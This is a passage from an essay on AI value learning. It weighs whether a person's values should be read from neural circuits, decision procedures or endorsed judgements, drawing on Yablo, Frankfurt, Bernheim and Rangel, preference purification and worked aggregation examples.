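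Eberhardt and Lee also object that leaving out some variables and then grouping states may give a different result from grouping first. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) describes a similar problem with time, where grouping states and then stepping forward in time can give a different result from stepping forward first. This is the same problem that ruled out describing the animal at the dispenser by its hunger alone. Hoel's 2025 version discards groupings that have this problem.

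Even a consistent grouping can leave out what matters to someone. Suppose A is an hour of music, B an hour of boredom and C an hour of toothache, and each is equally likely to lead to any of the three. Grouping them gives the highest score under both of Hoel's theories because their effects are the same. The person would presumably object to a description of their life that didn't distinguish music from toothache. The 2013 theory usually selects one level, and the 2025 theory credits several. Neither gives a reason to expect the person's values to be at the level with the highest score.

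### Causes that fit their effects

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it includes enough to bring the effect about and nothing the effect didn't need. The criterion applies to one effect at a time. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet triangle. Yablo says she pecked because it was red rather than because it was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at crimson. "It was coloured" leaves out too much, because she wouldn't have pecked at blue. Hoel's example of a thermostat follows the same pattern. The temperature of the room explains the reading better than the exact position of every particle does, because many other arrangements would have given the same reading.

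James Woodward restated the idea in terms of interventions. A well-chosen cause is a variable whose changes correspond to changes in the effect, and which leaves out distinctions that make no difference to the effect. He applied this to experiments in which neuroscientists used activity in a monkey's parietal cortex to work out which target the monkey intended to reach for. Many firing patterns can accompany the intention to reach for a given target, and any of them would have led to the same reach. The intention is therefore a better candidate for the cause of the reach than the exact pattern that occurred.

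This is the best non-ethical case for reading values above the level of neurons. It doesn't require denying that neurons cause movements, or averaging over situations whose differences matter to the effect. For example, being in the pub is proportional to Victor's relapse, while merely not smoking isn't.

But the answer can depend on which alternatives we consider. If the pigeon only sees scarlet and blue things, "scarlet rather than blue" matches her pecking as well as "red rather than blue" does. The answer also depends on which effect we are explaining. If she pecks harder at scarlet than at crimson, the exact shade is proportional to the force of her peck, even though redness is proportional to whether she pecks at all. Similarly, a monkey's intention may explain which target it reaches for, while a detailed pattern of neural firing explains why its hand moved a few milliseconds early.

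Proportionality can select a level for each effect, but the level differs between effects. The runner's plan to drink at every station is proportional to her reaching for the next cup, while the concentration of salt in her blood is proportional to the seizure she may have an hour later. An AI that knew both facts would still not know whether to hand her the cup.

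## Can the level be chosen on ethical grounds?

Most people would want the AI to keep the cup back. The runner drinks on a schedule only because she hopes to finish the race in good health, and another cup could put her in hospital. This judgement rests on a view about which of her wants has authority over how others should treat her, not on simplicity or causal strength. If people could state that view in general terms, it might pick out the level at which we find the values that have this authority.

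### Endorsement, experience and choice

One view is that the wants a person endorses should have authority. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described three addicts who all take the same drug. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to prevail over his craving. Another is glad of his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. On Frankfurt's account, the unwilling addict has sided with his desire to abstain, which makes that desire more truly his own. An AI that followed this account would help the unwilling addict quit and leave the willing one alone, but it would have no basis for deciding how to treat the wanton.

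Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about one's desires is only another desire, so we can ask what gives it special authority. He looked instead to what a person judges worth doing. His example is a mother who feels a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. However strong the urge is, she gives drowning the child no value at all, not even a small value that her other concerns outweigh.

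Endorsement favours the intentional level, because it is the whole person who judges something worthwhile and can give reasons for that judgement. But June Ku looks for something similar at the cognitive level, a higher-order utility function. Endorsement therefore specifies a role, and researchers still have to find out which description of the brain best captures whatever fills it.

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is an awkward case for this view. Huck believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When the chance comes he can't do it, and he blames his own weakness. An AI that served the values Huck endorses would help him hand Jim over. A defender can say that Huck would reject slavery if he thought about it longer. Perhaps he would, but then the AI would be deferring to a more thoughtful Huck who doesn't exist, and somebody would have to decide what kind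 of thinking would produce him.

A second view is that what matters ethically is how a person's life feels to them. This favors a lower level of description, such as the circuits for liking or the brain states whose symmetry Michael Johnson hoped to measure. The view is most plausible for infants, animals and people with severe dementia, who feel pain but may have no considered view of it. The standard objection is that some people knowingly accept a worse experience. In his last illness, Sigmund Freud refused most painkillers stronger than aspirin because he would rather think in pain than be comfortable and muddled. An AI that read his values from the circuits for liking would have given him morphine against his wishes.

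Experience also has no single measure. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by a degree. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, but it ended less painfully, and most people chose to repeat it. They evidently remembered it as the better trial, even though it was worse when the pain is added up moment by moment.

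The appeal of respecting actual choices is that adults are entitled to run their own lives, even badly, and an AI that follows their choices has less room to substitute its designers' opinions. This favours the intentional level in the economists' strict form, where what happens inside the head matters only as evidence of what someone would choose. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes a problem case. American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, though they know that the traffic comes from the right. Letting a visitor step in front of a bus would not be a way of respecting him, even though he chose to step out.

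### A ranking that never overrules a choice

Choices can also conflict, which gives welfare economics a problem much like the AI's. Economists traditionally judged a policy by whether it gave people more of what they would choose. But in one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students who could take either a mug or money valued the mug at $3.12. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that the gap looks irrational but doesn't show which price is wrong.

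Most proposals for dealing with such cases equate welfare with well-being, as Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, observes. The criterion that Bernheim and Rangel put forward, in a paper that reached its journal in 2009, relies on choice alone. They describe a choice situation by a set of options *X* and an "ancillary condition" *d*, which is anything that may sway the person but that an evaluator treats as irrelevant, such as the order of a list. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options the person is willing to choose in that situation. Then *x* ranks above *y* only if

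*y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*), for every *X* containing both *x* and *y* and every *d*.

In other words, *y* must never be chosen when *x* is available.

Suppose Joe is ordering a snack for next week. He chooses an apple if he orders just after lunch and a chocolate bar if he orders late in the afternoon, when he is hungrier. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found this tendency among office workers. Joe never chooses a rice cake when either of the others is available. The criterion ranks the apple and the chocolate above the rice cake, but it doesn't determine which of the two is better for him.

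The criterion's rankings can't form a cycle. If it ranked an apple above a banana, a banana above a cake and a cake above an apple, Joe could choose none of them when offered all three, because he never chooses an option when one ranked above it is available. But he has to choose one. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. If Joe ever takes *y* when he could have had *x*, any rule that ranks *x* above *y* implies that he chose wrongly on that occasion.

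An evaluator still has to separate the options from the conditions. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red when an AI picks it for Joe, so its colour belongs to the option. "Chosen by Joe at five o'clock" would no longer be true if the AI chose, so the time of choosing is a condition. They allow that other analysts may separate the two differently. This matters because if a chocolate bar chosen when hungry counted as a different good, Joe's afternoon order would no longer conflict with his lunchtime one.

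If conflicts are common, the criterion will rank very few options. Bernheim and Rangel would sharpen it by discarding choices made by someone who misperceived the options, and they think neuroscience can help identify those choices. Suppose a man picks one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we will go by the first choice. We should do the same if a brain scan shows damage to the circuits he reads with. The same reasoning excludes the tourist's step into the road and, given their account of addiction, they would apply it to drug use near a cue.

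They are less hopeful about letting people choose between their own choices. If Joe wants chocolate when he is hungry and an apple when he isn't, he could say in advance which of these choices should count. But he would be in some state of hunger when he said it, so his answer would be one more choice made under a condition. Steiner's meta-preferences lead to the same regress.

### The agent in the shell

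Many economists go further than discarding a few suspect choices. They treat inconsistency itself as a sign of error and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the error, a practice known as preference purification. In one method, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, resets its terms for loss aversion and distorted probabilities to the values a perfectly rational chooser would have, and uses the result to choose the treatment. An AI that blamed Greta's refusal of small bets on a noisy sense of number, and so took the bets for her, would be purifying her preferences in much the same way.

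According to Infante and colleagues, this practice treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences and reasons perfectly, but the shell distorts the information the agent receives and the instructions it gives. Psychologists study the shell, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would form its preferences.

Infante and colleagues' main argument uses the example of Joe, who takes the cream cake if it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and the fruit if the fruit is at the front. They compare him with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal what Joe really prefers. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the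 cake. But as far as Infante and colleagues know, no rule of reasoning determines how to combine the two. If neither consideration outweighs the other, he can follow his inclination towards whatever is in front without making a mistake. Removing every error from Joe's reasoning would then leave his choices inconsistent.

If rationality required SuperReasoner to settle on one or the other, he could toss a coin and stick to the result. He would then have a consistent preference, but he would have just invented it, and there would be no reason to think that Joe had held it all along.

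One reply identifies the inner agent with a real part of the mind. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic processes from slow, reflective ones, and the reflective ones might make the rational choices. Luke Muehlhauser has similarly hoped to find a utility function in the brain's planning system. Infante and colleagues answer that the reflective processes evolved later, to support the automatic ones, so we can't assume that they could make all of a person's decisions on their own or that their preferences would be consistent if they did.

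The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised, gave a better reply. He described a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each binge as soon as it is over. He argued that we can tell she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational, without supposing that an agent inside her has worked this out. His critics maintained in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that the example makes sense only if we assume such an agent.

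Hausman seems right about this woman. We can take her purified preferences to be the ones she would have if her attitudes were consistent, without making any claim about a hidden mechanism. But his example is easy because her concern for her health, her knowledge and her regret all favour the same choice. Joe regrets neither snack. He could make his attitudes consistent by always taking the cake or by always taking the fruit, so consistency gives no reason to favour either. Hausman's reply therefore lets us purify preferences without relying on bad psychology, but it gives no answer in many of the cases where an AI would need one.

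Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are obvious. If two companies sell the same electricity and a confused customer picks the more expensive one, we can safely assume that she wanted to pay less. They also warn against using happiness to settle harder cases, because people's reports of their life satisfaction depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

### What no recording can identify

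Zhu's 2026 paper offers a formal account of how far brain data could help. Its author was an undergraduate at University College London and it appeared in a peer-reviewed student journal, so the argument has to stand on its own merits. The first half proves the point that the two commuters illustrated, that recordings can sometimes separate models of a person when choices can't. The proof splits the probability of everything we observe into two factors:

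*P*(choices, recordings) = *P*(choices) × *P*(recordings | choices).

The first factor is the same for two models that predict the same choices, so only the second can tell them apart.

How well recordings can distinguish between models of value depends on what we assume about the link between a value and its signal. Suppose one model gives three dishes the values 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 1, 2 and 10. If firing rises in a straight line with value, recordings can show which model is right. If it may rise along any curve, both models fit, because recordings then reveal only the order of the dishes. Zhu also requires that the noise in the recordings be the same under both models, and that researchers decide in advance which links between value and signal to allow.

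These conditions are hard to meet. In principle, brain recordings could distinguish a teenager who starts smoking as part of a rational plan from one whose brain responds to cues. Zhu concludes that the present evidence can't make this distinction, because it comes largely from animals and from smokers looking at pictures in scanners rather than from actual purchases.

The second half concerns the welfare criterion, *U*, which says how good each action in each situation is for the person. An evaluator uses it to score a policy *p*:

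*W*(*p*) = E[Σ *g*ᵗ *U*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], summed over times *t*,

where *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the person's situation and action at time *t*, and *g* is a discount factor that the evaluator picks. *U* appears nowhere else. It plays no part in producing the person's choices or her brain signals, so every possible set of data is exactly as probable under one criterion as under another. If two criteria disagree about whether taking away Ruth's ashtrays would make her better off, no experiment on Ruth can decide between them.

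One could object that Zhu gets this result by definition, by keeping *U* out of the model of the person from the start. People's opinions about what is good for them influence what they say and do. If a person's welfare consists in what she endorses, then an interview or a scan can provide evidence about her welfare. That is correct, but the interview can't show that welfare consists in endorsement. Someone who thinks that only pleasure counts could accept the whole transcript and still deny it.

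The conclusion that a claim about welfare needs an ethical step beyond the data is not new, and Zhu credits it to earlier writers, including Bernheim. The more established source is Bernheim's appraisal of neuroeconomics, published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2009. He thought that people had often misunderstood and overstated what the field could offer economics, but that it could offer something. His work with Rangel shows how it might help with ethical questions. Once we have decided that only choices based on a correct view of the options should count, a scan can help to disqualify a choice. Zhu mainly adds a precise statement of which step the data can't justify.

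Governments routinely take that step. The official assessment behind the United Kingdom's tobacco law valued a year of life in good health at £70,000 and discounted future health by 1.5 per cent a year. Neither figure is a fact about a smoker's brain. New Zealand passed a similar ban on sales to younger generations in 2022 and repealed it in 2024, before it took effect, though smokers' brains had presumably not changed in between.

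### Three levels and three options

If we can't decide which level has authority, perhaps we could consult several and combine the results. The figures in the following example are invented. Tomas can move to his daughter's town, rent a flat there each winter, or stay where he is. We will assume that he has a value signal for these options, though Hayden and Niv give some reason to doubt it.

| Option | Intentional level: how far he endorses it, out of 10 | Cognitive level: what his decision procedure treats it as worth, in thousands of pounds | Circuit level: extra spikes a second in a value signal |
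|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| Rent each winter | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Stay | 2 | 10 | 12 |

Tomas believes a grandfather should be on hand, so he endorses moving. His decision procedure gives more weight to the cost of selling his house and ranks renting first. His value signal is high for evenings with the choir and lowest for moving, which would end them.

A unanimity rule ranks one option above another only if every level does. It resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which they show amounts to unanimity among a person's "selves" when each condition brings out one consistent set of preferences and every menu of options can occur in every condition. For Tomas, all three levels rank renting above staying, so the AI can advise him not to stay. The rule can't compare moving with renting, because he endorses moving more but the other two levels rank renting higher. It can't compare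 moving with staying either, because the circuit level's ranking of them differs from the other two.

Under the unanimity rule, a different ordering at any one level is also enough to prevent a ranking. If we added a biophysical description on which Tomas's body tends to conserve energy, and counted that tendency as a value, staying would come first at that level and the rule would rank nothing. Someone still has to decide which levels to include, which is much of what the rule was meant to avoid.

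A majority vote would select renting over moving by two levels to one. But if we split the intentional level into what Tomas says and what he does, and both favour moving, the vote is tied. Bernheim and Rangel reject a rule that follows a person's most frequent choices partly for this reason, since an analyst can add variations of a situation at will.

A weighted rule can always produce an answer. It multiplies each figure by a weight for its level and adds up the results. With equal weights, moving scores 25, renting 40 and staying 24, so Tomas should rent. If we record his endorsement out of 100 instead of 10, the scores become 106, 94 and 42, and he should move, even though nothing about him has changed. Before we can add the columns, we need to know how many spikes a second matter as much as one point of endorsement, and neither an interview nor an electrode measures that.

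The usual remedy is to rescale each level so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Moving then totals 1.20, renting 2.57 and staying 0.80, so renting comes first whatever units we began with. But suppose a travel agent offers Tomas a permanent cabin on a cruise ship. He endorses it at only 2, his procedure would have him pay £60,000 to avoid it, and the brochure sets off 44 extra spikes a second. Adding the cabin extends the range of two of the scales, which puts moving ahead of renting even though the cabin itself comes last. The totals become 1.90 for moving, 1.82 for renting, 1.08 for staying and 1.00 for the cabin.

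We could ask Tomas how to convert one column into another, but then the weights for all three would depend on the intentional level. There may also be no correct conversion rate. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that describing a person by a single utility function overlooks the possibility that some of their values have no common measure. They suggest that AI systems could use models that leave some options unranked. If some of Tomas's values have no common measure, the gaps in the unanimous ranking are accurate and the weighted total hides them.

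### Whether the choice is circular

Choosing the level on ethical grounds may seem circular, because the AI is supposed to learn a person's values, including his ethical ones, and designers would have to settle an ethical question before it could begin. For example, designers who believe that only pleasure matters will have the AI read values from the circuits for liking, and it will report that everyone it examines values pleasure. Its findings may show which things please Tomas, but they are not evidence that pleasure is what he cares about.

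The reasoning is sometimes less circular than this. A hospital may hold that adults are entitled to refuse treatment, ask a patient for her wishes, and learn that she is a Jehovah's Witness who will not accept blood. The hospital needed an ethical principle before it could ask, but that principle was about how to treat patients and didn't include her religious beliefs, which the staff learned from her and may think mistaken. Similarly, designers can rely on a principle about whose say counts and still discover values that surprise them.

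Their principle isn't neutral, however, because the person may reject it. Endorsement handles this somewhat better than the other two grounds. If the AI goes by what a woman endorses, and she thinks her mother's judgement should override her own, the AI can find this out and consult the mother. If it goes by the feelings her circuits register, her opinion that feelings matter less than duty will never count. Going by her choices falls in between, since she can choose to defer to her mother but can't easily choose that her choices shouldn't matter. This is a reason to start from endorsement with anyone who can object. It doesn't help with an infant, and it doesn't make Huck's case any easier.

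Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in them, rather than base the ethical decision on what is in the individual's head. Each of the three grounds might then suit a different job. An AI that controls an anaesthetic should attend to what the patient feels, one that carries out her orders to buy shares should go by what she chooses, and one that helps her write a will should ask what she endorses. The right level would vary with the task, and people could argue about each case without first agreeing on a theory of welfare. But a general-purpose assistant that looked after Tomas's health, managed his money and advised him about his family would have several roles at once, and his question about moving falls under all of them.
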